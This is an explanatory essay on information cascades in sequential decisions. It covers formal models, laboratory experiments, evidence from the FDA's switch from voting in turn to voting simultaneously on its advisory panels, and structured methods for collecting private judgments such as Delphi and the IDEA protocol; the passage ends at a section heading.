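# Preventing information cascades by collecting private judgments before a decision

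## How private information is lost when people act in turn

An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each person's best choice no longer depends on what that person privately knows. Cascades can start when people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to elections, financial markets, law and consumer products. It also applies to committees, such as hiring panels, benches of judges and groups deciding whether an AI system is safe to release. The members of a committee may together have ample evidence for the right answer and still choose the wrong one, because most of them never act on the evidence they have.

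People have proposed many ways to prevent this loss of private information, including voting simultaneously, writing down judgments before a discussion, having junior members speak first, publishing the evidence, and rewarding dissenters who turn out to be right. Each changes a different step in the process, and whether it helps depends on what was going wrong at that step.

### The model

Two papers, published two months apart, set out the theory. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. A hundred diners arrive in turn, each with a private signal, which is imperfect evidence that the others cannot see. All the signals are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the diner whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner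 infers the first one's signal from her choice. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the initial odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after, and all hundred eat at A.

If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have learned what it was and gone to B, and so would everyone after. Joining the queue at A left her no worse off in expectation, but it left the people behind her worse off. Banerjee called this effect the "herd externality".

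Banerjee's formal model is more elaborate than the restaurant example, with a continuous range of options, only one of which yields a return. Most later work starts from the two-option model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). One of the two options is right, and both are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, which is greater than one half, and signals are independent given which option is right. People choose in a fixed order, and each sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier signals. Each person wants only to be right, with no reward for agreeing with others or penalty for disagreeing.

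Suppose p is 0.7 and a panel votes in turn to approve or reject a proposal. The first member has only her own signal, so she follows it. If she approves, the members who vote after her can tell that her signal favoured approval.

The second member has two pieces of evidence, the first member's signal and his own. If both favour approval, he approves, and the odds that he is right are 0.7² to 0.3², or 49 to 9. If hers favours approval and his favours rejection, the two cancel and the odds are even. We assume for now that an indifferent member follows their own signal, so he rejects. His vote therefore reveals his signal, just as the first vote revealed hers.

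Suppose the first two members both approved and the third member's signal favours rejection. She counts two signals for approval and one against, so approval has a 70% chance of being right, and she approves. With a favourable signal she would also have approved, with about 93% confidence. Since her vote is the same either way, the fourth member learns nothing from it. He has the same two informative votes to weigh against his own signal, so he also approves whatever his signal is. Every later member does the same, so even fifty unanimous votes would reflect only the first two members' signals.

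If the first two votes split, they cancel out, and the third member is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one option leads by two.

Grouping the votes in pairs shows how often a cascade is wrong. Both members of a pair hold correct signals with probability p² (0.49) and both hold mistaken ones with probability (1−p)² (0.09). Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair that agrees starts the cascade, so the chance that it is wrong is (1−p)²/(p²+(1−p)²), which is 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. On average, about three and a half people reveal their signals before the cascade starts. Later votes add no information, so a longer queue does not change the chance of error.

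Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, gives the natural comparison: if voters are each right with the same probability above one half, and independently of one another, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. With p at 0.7, a majority of nine independent votes is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of 25 less than 2%. The cascade, however many people join it, does slightly better than a majority of five and worse than a majority of seven. (The independence matters a good deal. Judges who rely on the same data, methods or assumptions have correlated errors, and more votes do little to cancel a mistake that all the voters share.)

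The figure of 15.5% also assumes that people who are indifferent follow their own signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed instead that they toss a coin. Two approvals in a row may then reflect one signal and one coin toss, but the third member still does best to follow them, and the share of wrong cascades at p = 0.7 rises to about 25%. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, derives the share for any mixture of the two rules. In their laboratory sessions, 85% of indifferent people followed their signal, and at that rate the formula gives 19%.

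Chance of a wrong outcome, by the accuracy of each signal:

| Accuracy of one signal (p) | One person alone | Cascade, ties follow own signal | Cascade, ties by coin | Majority of nine independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 31% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 6% | 0.1% |

With weak signals, a majority vote of nine people is not much more accurate than a cascade, but the vote can become more accurate with more voters. At p = 0.6, the majority of 101 votes is wrong only about 2% of the time, while the cascade's error rate stays at 31%.

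### Visible choices and visible signals

The panel in the example has plenty of evidence, but its members have no way to share it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, compares a group whose members see only their predecessors' choices with one whose members also see their predecessors' signals.

Suppose the first two signals favour approval and all the later ones favour rejection. If only choices are visible, the third member approves, and so does everyone after her. If signals are visible, the third member still approves, since the count is two to one for approval, but the fourth member can see that her signal favoured rejection. His own signal makes the count two all, so he follows it and rejects. The fifth member's signal makes it three to two against approval, so the fifth member rejects too. When signals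 are visible, a person who votes against their own signal still adds it to the common pool, and as the pool grows, the law of large numbers eventually brings the group to the right answer.

In both groups nearly everyone ends up agreeing. Economists call such agreement herding, whatever its cause, and an outsider who sees only a unanimous vote cannot tell how many signals it reflects. Seeing predecessors' choices still helps a person late in the queue. At p = 0.7, it raises their chance of being right from 70% to 84.5%, or to about 75% if people break ties by tossing a coin. Seeing their predecessors' signals instead would raise it towards 100%.

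How much a choice reveals depends partly on how many options there are. "Approve" covers every belief from just over 50% to certainty, so the others can't see the third member's doubts from her vote. If she had to name a probability, she would say 70% with an unfavourable signal and 93% with a favourable one, and the fourth member could tell which signal she had. Cascades generally do not form when people can choose from a continuous range and the payoffs make small differences in belief worth acting on. In Banerjee's model, they form despite a continuous range because a near miss earns nothing, so people copy a predecessor's choice exactly or not at all.

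### Why cascades are fragile

Confidence does not grow during a cascade. In the worked example, someone who sees only the votes should give approval an 84.5% chance of being right after two approvals, and the same chance after two thousand. Suppose a public test result then favours rejection and is as reliable as one member's signal. The effective lead for approval falls from two signals to one. The next member whose own signal favours rejection is indifferent, follows that signal and rejects, and votes carry information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that when members break ties by tossing a coin, even a public signal somewhat weaker than one person's private signal is enough to end the cascade, because members know that one of the two votes that started it may have been a coin toss.

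Occasional public evidence can therefore make a correct cascade much more likely. They calculated that, with p at 0.75 and ties broken by a coin toss, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no public information arrives, 0.86 if an average of one signal becomes public along the way, and 0.98 if an average of ten do.

Early disclosure can backfire, though. If a public report comes out before anyone has decided, and it is slightly more reliable than each person's own signal, even the first person should follow it, so no private signal affects any decision. When p is 0.7, the group is wrong almost 30% of the time, instead of 15.5% without the report, although every member started out better informed. A very reliable report would help everyone.

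### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a laboratory test of the model in 1997. Six people in turn guessed which of two urns was being used, and each was paid for a correct guess. Before guessing, each person saw one private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. A draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses favored one urn strongly enough for a cascade to start. Goeree and colleagues later tabulated 45 of the sequences and found that 64% contained a cascade that lasted to the end, while 27% contained a cascade that somebody broke. In theory, one cascade in five would settle on the wrong urn at that level of accuracy, if people followed their own draw when the evidence was tied.

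The subjects followed cascades less often than the theory predicts. When a person's own draw contradicted the cascade, they went against it more than a quarter of the time. This makes little difference in a queue of six, but it adds up in a longer one.

Goeree and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 20 or 40 people in a row. Cascades formed in every sequence, and nearly all of them collapsed. Only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people, and 8 of 116 sequences of 40, contained a cascade that lasted to the end. Of the people who chose against a cascade, 84% held a private signal that contradicted it, so their choices gave later people new information. When a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it in more than 21% of cases, while a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one in fewer than 6%.

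This self-correction is real but slow. Most of the wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong answer. The self-correction may also be partly due to the weak signals, which were only 56% or 67% accurate. In one extra session with signals that were 75% accurate, 28 of 30 sequences contained a cascade that nobody broke. A committee of well-informed people might be closer to that last case, in which cascades are less often wrong and less often challenged.

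*Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people with weak signals guessed in turn while a second group with better signals watched them and guessed too. In theory, cascades are fragile because a better-informed person whose signal contradicts the cascade should overrule it, however long it has run. The main finding, in the published version by Ziegelmeyer et al., was that cascades are not fragile. Weakly informed people also became more likely to follow as the number of identical guesses grew, although the theory implies that guesses after the first few should have no effect.

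The two experiments can be reconciled. If people sometimes break a cascade when their evidence contradicts it, then a long unbroken cascade is some evidence that the shared choice is right, and giving it extra weight is reasonable up to a point. Goeree and colleagues modelled behaviour on these lines, assuming that people err more often when they have less to lose by it. In their model, every choice conveys a little information, and a cascade becomes less likely to collapse the longer it lasts. A long-standing consensus on a real committee may therefore be harder to overturn than the 1992 theory suggests. Members may stick to it despite a contrary fact because they read more into the consensus than the signals behind it can support.

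### Three reasons to agree with earlier speakers

So far, everyone has agreed only because other people's choices are evidence. There are two other common reasons for agreeing, and a real meeting usually involves some of each.

People may imitate earlier speakers even if they don't believe those speakers are right. One reason is reputation. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, which both of the 1992 papers discuss, a manager imitates a predecessor to look able to whoever judges managers. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen later modelled expert advisers with a similar motive. The other reason is social pressure, either because the group punishes deviants or because people dislike standing apart from it.

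It matters which of the three causes is at work, because a remedy for one may not work for the others. The third panel member in the worked example believes that approval is 70% likely to be right, so she will still approve if she is given a secret ballot after hearing the first two votes. A member who was afraid of the chair would use the same ballot to reject. Secrecy late in the process thus relieves pressure and, to some extent, worries about reputation, but it does not affect inference, which has already happened. The laboratory results above bear mainly on inference. Goeree and colleagues' subjects, for instance, interacted only through computers and were paid privately, and they were paid more for correct guesses, so they had little reason to impress or placate anyone.

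Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also pointed out that conformity enforced by sanctions grows stronger as more people conform, whereas a cascade in their model does not.

### Where each remedy intervenes

In the sequential process, a person receives a signal, sees what others chose, weighs the two, and makes a choice the next person will see. Simultaneous voting removes the second step, so each vote reflects only the voter's own information. Banerjee noted that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few deciders from seeing one another's choices. Collecting written judgments before a discussion records what each person thinks before the others can influence it, and still allows the discussion. An anti-seniority rule, under which the least senior or least expert member speaks first, lets everyone still see earlier choices but changes whose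 choices those are. Publishing the evidence behind a judgment, or letting people question their predecessors, passes on the signal along with the choice. Rewards for dissent that proves right change how people weigh the two, because a person with a contrary signal has more to gain by acting on it, but they require that somebody eventually finds out who was right. Peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a report by comparing it with other people's reports, tries to encourage honest reporting even when nobody ever finds out who was right.

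## Deciding at the same time instead of in turn

Simultaneous voting is the most direct way to prevent a cascade. Nobody sees a vote until everyone has committed to one, so a member who wants to be right can rely only on her own signal. Wiedman (2014) proves in *Good Information Cascades* that, among experts of unequal skill, a member whose signal is better than a coin toss does best to vote for the option it favours, even if she suspects that everyone else knows more. Readers of the result can therefore treat each vote as one signal.

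The gain depends on the size of the committee. Suppose the panel from the worked example decides by majority, with each member's signal right 70% of the time.

Chance that the panel decides wrongly (p = 0.7, ties follow own signal):

| Members | Voting in turn | Voting at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 16.0% | 9.9% |
| 25 | 15.5% | 1.7% |

With three members, the two procedures do equally well. If the first two agree, they already form a majority, so the third can ignore her signal without changing the outcome. If they split, she follows her signal. With five or more members, people who vote in turn ignore some signals that the majority could have used, and with 25 members they ignore nearly all of them.

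These figures assume that members vote without knowing what the others think. If they have argued all day and everyone knows the chair's position, voting at the same time does not make their votes independent. It does not correct errors that members share either, such as misreading the same trial in the same way. A yes-or-no vote also does not record how sure each member is.

Deciding at the same time has a further disadvantage when people are choosing for themselves and not for a group. Suppose a hundred hospitals must each decide whether to adopt a treatment, and each has one signal that is right 70% of the time. If they all decide at the same time, 30 of them choose wrongly on average. If they decide in turn and watch one another, only 16 do. Rasmusen (2020), in the unfinished draft *Informational Cascades Are Good, Not Bad*, argues that cascades look bad because economists compare them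 with an ideal in which everybody pools their information, but that people who could not see earlier choices would do worse still. He is right about the hospitals, but some of them could perhaps decide without seeing the others' choices, and the rest could learn from the result.

### A blind first group

Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied a design in which an organiser makes a first group decide without seeing one another's choices, and everyone after them sees what the whole group chose. The people in the first group are called "guinea pigs". According to Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, an economist named Smith had already proposed restricting what some people can see, and Sgroi worked out how large the first group should be.

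Suppose five people decide blind, again with p at 0.7. If four or five of them agree, their choice leads by at least three, and the sixth person follows it whatever her own signal is. The chance that four or five of them agree on the wrong option is 3.1%. If the five split three to two, the sixth person's signal can at most cancel the lead, so she follows her signal, and the process continues until one option leads by two. It ends in a wrong cascade about 5% of the time if the majority of the five was right, and about 41% of the time if it was wrong. Weighted by how often each case arises, the overall chance of a wrong cascade is 9.9%, down from 15.5%.

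A blind group of two would change nothing, because the first two people reveal their signals anyway. A group of three lowers the figure to 12.5%. Adding a fourth blind person doesn't lower it further, because she would have followed her own signal anyway in every case where it mattered.

The third, fourth and fifth people are right less often when they choose blind. Each is right 70% of the time, compared with 78%, 78% and 82% in an ordinary queue, where they could see the choices before theirs. People after the blind group do better, but the gain grows slowly along the queue. The sixth person gains less than two percentage points, while people far back go from 84.5% to about 90%. In total, a blind group of five reduces the number of wrong choices only if the queue has at least twelve people. In shorter queues, it produces more wrong choices than letting everyone look.

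Nobody in the blind group shares in the benefit, so each of them would look at the others' choices if they could. The organiser has to enforce the rule or pay people to accept it. Banerjee observed that people might agree to such a rule before they know their places in the queue, which is a reason to settle it early. Sgroi also considered the problem for a firm selling a product, and suggested that promotions can be understood as an attempt to overcome the herd externality. Even if the product is good, the first few customers may happen to get misleading signals, and everyone else may copy them. The firm can reduce that risk by getting many people to try the product early and separately.

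Bahar and colleagues attribute to this line of work the result that the best size for the blind group grows without limit as the population grows, while the group's share of the population shrinks towards zero. Adding two people to the group makes those two less accurate but everyone after them slightly more accurate, so a longer queue can justify a larger group. The following group sizes minimise the total number of wrong choices for the hospitals and for smaller populations with the same signals.

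| People in the queue | Best blind group | Wrong choices on average, no blind group | Wrong choices on average, best blind group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 11 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 15 | 16.0 | 7.4 |

Groups need to be larger when signals are weaker. Bahar and colleagues show that if each signal is right with probability 0.5 + δ, then 1/(4δ²ε) people who decide without seeing each other's choices are enough for their majority to be right with probability above 1 − ε. This bound is very cautious. If each signal is right with probability 0.7, the formula gives 125 people for a 95% chance of a correct majority, although 17 are enough.

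All of this assumes that the organiser controls who goes first. If people arrive in an unpredictable order, the designated guinea pigs may turn up last, too late for their independent choices to help anyone else. Bahar and colleagues solve this with a celebrities graph, in which a small group of celebrities can see everyone else's choices, and everyone else can see only the celebrities' choices. Most early arrivals are ordinary people, who see no earlier choices and so decide independently. The first celebrity to arrive sees a large independent sample and follows its majority, and later arrivals copy the celebrity. The proof requires nearly twelve million people at p = 0.7 to guarantee that 90% choose correctly, but simulations on more realistic networks suggest that much smaller populations benefit too.

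Another option is to scatter the blind decisions along the queue. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) analyses a queue in which the person in place t ignores everyone else and follows their own signal with probability c/t, for some constant c. Nobody knows which of their predecessors did so. The chance of error then falls in proportion to 1/t, the fastest rate possible in the model, whereas a blind group of fixed size leaves a permanent risk of error. A wrong cascade can always be broken later. The number of people who decide blind in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the queue's length.

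An organiser can achieve only so much by controlling what people see. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) considers a planner who observes all the earlier choices and decides what to tell each new person about them. The planner must meet a strict standard, which is that the expected number of people who ever choose wrongly stays finite, even in an endless queue. If people left to themselves would not meet this standard, no policy of disclosing and withholding information can make them meet it, and a finite budget for payments does not help either. A planner who could dictate how people respond to their signals could meet the standard for a broad class of signals. The planner fails because people who are free to choose will always combine what they are told with what they know to suit themselves rather than to inform their successors.

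A committee that reaches a single decision, though, does better when all its members vote blind than when only a first group does. If five of nine members vote blind and the other four then vote in turn, the majority is wrong 11.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% if all nine vote at once. The reason for letting some people see earlier choices was that people suffer from their own wrong choices, but a committee member is affected by the committee's decision rather than by her own vote.

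### When voting in turn loses nothing

The best-known theoretical objection to the case against voting in turn comes from Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione, who found in 2000 that sequential voting can do as well as simultaneous voting. Wiedman explains that their result differs from that of the cascade models because it rests on a different assumption about motives. The cascade models assume that each person wants their own choice to be right, while Dekel and Piccione assume that members care about the group's decision and not about how their own votes look.

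In the earlier example, the third member of a nine-member panel has seen two approvals and has a signal that favours rejection. Approval is 70% likely to be right, so if she wants her own vote to be right, she approves. If she instead cares only about the panel's decision, her vote changes the outcome only if the other eight members split four to four. If they are all voting with their signals, such a split means that their evidence cancels out, and her signal makes rejection more likely to be right. She therefore votes with her signal, as does everyone after her for the same reason, and no cascade starts.

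The logic is sound, but it depends on demanding assumptions about the members. The third member has to reason about six votes not yet cast and trust that the people casting them will reason the same way. If she expects everyone after her to approve regardless, her vote changes nothing and she has no reason to stand out. She also must not care about having been personally right. That seems unlikely for experts whose votes are publicly recorded under their names, but more plausible for members of a small board that announces only its joint decision.

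In 2009, Gershkov and Szentes went further and found that a sequential procedure is optimal. But Wiedman notes that members in their model do not see earlier votes. The procedure is closer to consulting experts privately, one at a time, than to going round a table, so the result does not support letting later voters see how earlier ones voted.

Wiedman accepts that cascades happen, but has a different objection of his own. He assumes that experts want their own votes to be right and that only some experts are competent. Each expert knows whether they are competent, but nobody else does. A decision-maker then tries to work out the right answer from the votes, but is not bound by them.

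If the experts vote at the same time, they all follow their own signals, but the decision-maker cannot tell whose vote deserves more weight. Two opposing votes cancel out, even if one came from a competent expert and the other from an incompetent one. If the experts vote in turn, the incompetent ones copy the person before them, because even a vote of unknown quality is better evidence than their own signal. This cascade loses the incompetent experts' information. Competent experts still follow their own signals, so an expert who contradicts the previous vote must be competent, and the decision-maker can give that vote extra weight.

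Whether this is a good trade depends on how common competent experts are. Take Wiedman's three-member committee and suppose that competent experts are right 90% of the time and incompetent ones 60%. A decision-maker who makes the best use of the votes is then right this often:

| Share of experts who are competent | Voting at the same time | Voting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| 30% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
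| 50% | 84.4% | 86.3% |
| 70% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

When competent experts are rare, voting in turn seldom reveals one, and the weak experts' signals are not used. When competent experts are common, two matching votes are such strong evidence that even a competent third expert follows them, so her information is lost too. Between these extremes, voting in turn does better, by two or three percentage points in this example.

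Voting in turn beats voting simultaneously only if the decision-maker reads the votes as the model requires, by watching who contradicted whom. If 30% of experts are competent and she simply follows the majority of the votes cast in turn, she is right 75.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a simultaneous vote. The result also depends on weak experts knowing that they are weak and deferring, because an overconfident expert who breaks with the previous speaker would look exactly like a competent one. That is a serious worry on a real panel, and an organiser can identify competent experts more directly, for example by checking how their past judgments turned out.

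Rasmusen adds that if gathering evidence takes effort, a committee may not want every member to do it, because much of the work will be redundant. Voting in turn lets later members skip it. He sketches this argument in a draft but does not prove it. He concedes that simultaneous voting would produce more effort and more information in total, but doubts that the extra information is worth the extra effort. When a panel of a dozen people is advising on a drug that millions may take, the effort required of its members seems a minor concern.

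### The switch at the US Food and Drug Administration

The best evidence from real committees comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where panels of outside experts advise on the hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. The panels include doctors, statisticians and patient representatives. They usually meet for a full day, hear from the manufacturer and FDA staff, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency doesn't have to follow the votes, but it usually does.

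Until August 2007, FDA panelists voted in turn. The chair picked someone to start, that person announced a vote and explained it, and then the next person did the same, which gave considerable influence to whoever spoke early. From 1 August, panelists pressed electronic buttons at the same time, and they said how they had voted and why only after the chair had announced the tally. The FDA said it wanted to keep earlier voters from swaying later ones, and its guidance cited Banerjee's 1992 paper. Theoretical models rarely change a regulator's procedure so directly. The change also let researchers compare the panels before and after it.

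Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how much herding there had been. They fitted a statistical model of how panelists combine their own assessment of a drug with the votes they have heard. They estimated that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way, and that panelists did so in 9% of the votes cast in turn. The second figure is much lower because willing panelists herd only when the earlier votes contradict their own view strongly enough, which doesn't happen for most people on most questions. On a panel of twelve, 9% is about one vote, enough to turn an eleven-to-one result into a unanimous one.

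Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, herded more than standing members. This fits the cascade model if they were less sure of their own judgment, but they may also have been reluctant to stand out as newcomers, so the difference doesn't show whether panelists were learning from earlier votes or yielding to pressure. The distinction matters less when choosing a voting procedure, because panelists who vote simultaneously can't see earlier votes and so can't learn from them or feel obliged to match them. From their estimates, Newham and Midjord concluded that simultaneous voting pools panelists' information better than voting in turn.

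A later, broader study in *Management Science*, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, draws on the transcripts of 563 panel meetings from 1999 to 2016, at which panels voted on 1,091 questions. Nearly 45% of the votes were unanimous before the switch, and about 26% were afterwards. Some of that fall came from changes in the panels and the questions over the years. After adjusting for these changes, the estimated chance of a unanimous vote fell from 0.445 to 0.321, a drop about two-thirds as large as the raw one.

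One would expect less unanimity if herding had stopped. Unanimity also matters in practice, because the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but only 81.8% of majority ones. If some of that unanimity came from people copying one another, the FDA was treating copied votes as independent confirmation.

The study's more surprising claim is that the main change came before anyone voted. A panelist who expects to hear others vote and explain their votes before her own turn can stay quiet during the discussion, since she will learn their views anyway. If she knows she'll have to vote without that help, she has a reason to ask questions while she still can. On this account, simultaneous voting works partly because members anticipate it, and it works only if they know the rule before the discussion begins.

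To test this, the researchers measured how widely each discussion ranged. They used a standard program that places words in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated how far the words in each transcript spread out. After the switch, the average spread per dimension rose only slightly, by about 3.3%. The five dimensions that varied most, which accounted for about 30% of the variation, narrowed slightly, while nearly all the others widened. Panels may have spent a little less time on the usual topics and more on the less common ones.

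The share of questions that named another panel member also rose, from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal among members.

Meetings with broader discussions were less likely to end in a unanimous vote. The researchers calculated that broader discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity after the switch, and the remaining effect of the switch was not statistically significant. They argued that herding is at best an incomplete explanation for the fall.

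This is probably the weakest step in the chain. Nobody assigned panels to have broad or narrow discussions. A drug with messy evidence gives people more to talk about and also divides them, so breadth and disagreement would go together even if neither caused the other. An effect that is not statistically significant may also still exist. The estimate leaves nearly half of the fall unexplained by discussion, and its margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the original one. Newham and Midjord's figure of 9% herd votes is consistent with this. Both mechanisms may well have contributed, and a committee that adopts simultaneous voting benefits from both without needing to know how much each contributes.

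Voting on the panels was also not fully simultaneous. In 23 of the later meetings, members voted by raising their hands, so they could look around the room before voting. When a panel votes on several questions in one day, its members also see the result of the first vote before the second. The findings held up when the researchers excluded the hand-raising meetings, and again when they excluded every vote after the first round.

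### Did the panels give better advice?

Less unanimity and broader discussion do not show that the panels became more accurate. To assess accuracy, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined the outcomes of 215 new drugs that the FDA approved after a panel recommended them. It counted a drug as a mistake if the drug later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, or if the FDA later added a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug label, or strengthened an existing one.

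| Outcome after approval | Panels voting in turn | Panels voting at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell. The panels did not achieve this by becoming stricter, as they recommended 67% of the drugs they saw before the switch and 72% after it. (Whether they rejected fewer good drugs is impossible to say, because a drug that never reaches the market has no record to check.)

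There were only eleven withdrawals, however. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, chance alone would put six or more of them among the older drugs about one time in ten. The difference in new boxed warnings is too large to attribute to chance, but it has other problems.

One is time, because a drug approved in 2000 has had many more years to show harm than a drug approved in 2015, so the raw percentages make the later panels look better than they should. To account for this, the researchers used a model that compares the rate at which events occur while each drug is under observation. The drop in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the drop in withdrawals did not, and strengthened warnings were estimated to have increased, though with a huge margin of error. The significant result implies that simultaneous voting cut the rate of new boxed warnings by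 about 94%, which is hard to believe of any change in voting procedure. The model had only 20 such warnings and adjusted for many features of each meeting, and estimates made under those conditions are often exaggerated.

The figures also suggest that something besides the panels' judgment had changed. Before the switch, 27 of the 70 drugs (39%) already had a boxed warning when they were approved. After it, 77 of 145 (53%) did. The study's preferred explanation is that the later panels were better at spotting severe risks in advance. But the FDA decides what goes on a label, and it may have become more willing to include boxed warnings from the start. A drug that already has a boxed warning cannot receive a new one. If new and strengthened warnings are counted together, 20 of the 70 older drugs received one, compared with 20 of the 145 newer drugs. The rate still halves, from 29% to 14%,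 but that is a much smaller fall than the one from 33% to 9%. Neither comparison adjusts for the older drugs' longer time on the market.

Every panel switched to simultaneous voting on the same day, so no group of panels kept voting in turn for comparison. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the voting rule from anything else that changed at the FDA around 2007, such as its tightening of limits on panelists' conflicts of interest. The researchers adjusted for conflicts and for the make-up of the panels, compared meetings that had the same chair, and narrowed the window to three years on either side of the switch, and their main findings held. These checks support the findings about unanimity and discussion, which rest on hundreds of meetings and would be expected to shift as soon as the rule did. They provide much less support for the findings about drug outcomes, where there are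 few events and the harm may take a decade to appear.

There is good evidence that the switch to simultaneous voting made panels less unanimous, and fairly good evidence that it got members to draw more information out of one another. It is plausible but unproven that the switch kept dangerous drugs off the market or got them labelled sooner. An organisation deciding whether to copy the FDA doesn't need that proof, because hiding votes until everyone has cast one takes almost no effort and members can still explain themselves afterwards.

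## Collecting written judgments before discussion

Members of the FDA's panels now vote at the same time, but only after a day of discussion, by which time most of them know roughly what the others think. A committee that wants independent judgments has to collect them before anyone speaks. In several procedures for doing this, members write down their answers alone, then see or discuss one another's answers, and then usually get a chance to revise their own.

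Writing first has two advantages over a late vote. The organiser keeps a set of answers that nobody copied, whatever happens in the discussion, and members can give probabilities, which convey more than votes. Suppose two members of a panel think approval is 55% likely to be right, and a third, who has noticed something alarming in the data, thinks it is 5% likely. The panel would vote two to one to approve, although the average of the three probabilities is only 38%. If the members started from even odds and their evidence is independent, the combined probability that approval is right is about 7%.

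The benefit of the discussion afterwards is less clear, because it lets people correct misunderstandings and share evidence but also lets them start copying each other again.

### Four procedures

The Delphi method is the oldest of these procedures. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its central idea in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The participants never meet. Each fills in a questionnaire that asks for a number, such as the year in which some technology will arrive. The organiser works out the median answer and the quartiles (the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers) and sends these to the participants without names, and they may then change their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone outside the middle half to defend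 their answer or reconsider it. The group's answer is the median of the last round, so the participants don't have to reach agreement.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) justified each of Delphi's features as a fix for a fault of ordinary meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, summaries between rounds cut out irrelevant talk, and calculating the group's answer eases the pressure to conform. But asking only outliers to explain their answers may restore some of that pressure, since the easiest way to avoid writing an explanation is to move towards the median.

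In the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, people meet in one room and each silently writes a list of ideas in answer to a question. The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person at a time and writing it where everyone can see it. Nobody comments until the lists run out. The group then discusses each idea, mainly to make sure that everyone understands it. Members rank or score the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the scores. The technique suits questions such as what could go wrong with a product, where the main danger is leaving something out. It gives a junior member with an awkward idea less protection than Delphi does, because everyone sees who offered each idea.

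The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines Delphi's private estimates with direct discussion among the experts. It began when the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. Each expert first studies the questions alone. For a quantity, the expert writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies in the range. For the chance of a single event, the expert writes only a lowest, a highest and a best-guess probability, because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability. Experts give the extremes first so that they consider how the answer might be unusually high or low before they settle on a best guess.

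The facilitator then shows the experts how their estimates compare and leads a discussion. The experts check whether they understood the question in the same way, test one another's reasoning and share evidence, but they don't try to agree. Each then writes a second, final estimate in private, and an analyst combines these mathematically. Hemming and colleagues also advise organisers to withhold background data until the discussion, since experts who all read the same briefing may fix on the same figures. The exercise takes two to six weeks, after two weeks to four months of preparation. The protocol's main test was a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Groups improved when they had one discussion between their two estimates, but the people who ran those tests had also helped to develop the protocol.

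The fourth procedure comes from the 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They recommend that a group first split a decision into separate questions, such as how well a drug works, how serious its side effects are and how reliable the trials are. Different people assess the questions, as far as possible without knowing the answers to the others. At the decision meeting, the group takes one question at a time. Members write down their own ratings, see how much they differ, discuss them and rate again, which the book calls estimate-talk-estimate. They discuss the decision as a whole only after finishing all the questions. They then decide without a formula and may use their intuition.

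This protocol keeps each member's answers to different questions independent of each other, as well as independent of other members' answers. A member who liked the drug on the first morning has less opportunity to let that impression influence every later rating. The closest method that researchers have tested thoroughly is the structured job interview, which predicts performance better than an unstructured one.

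### Whether later exchange helps

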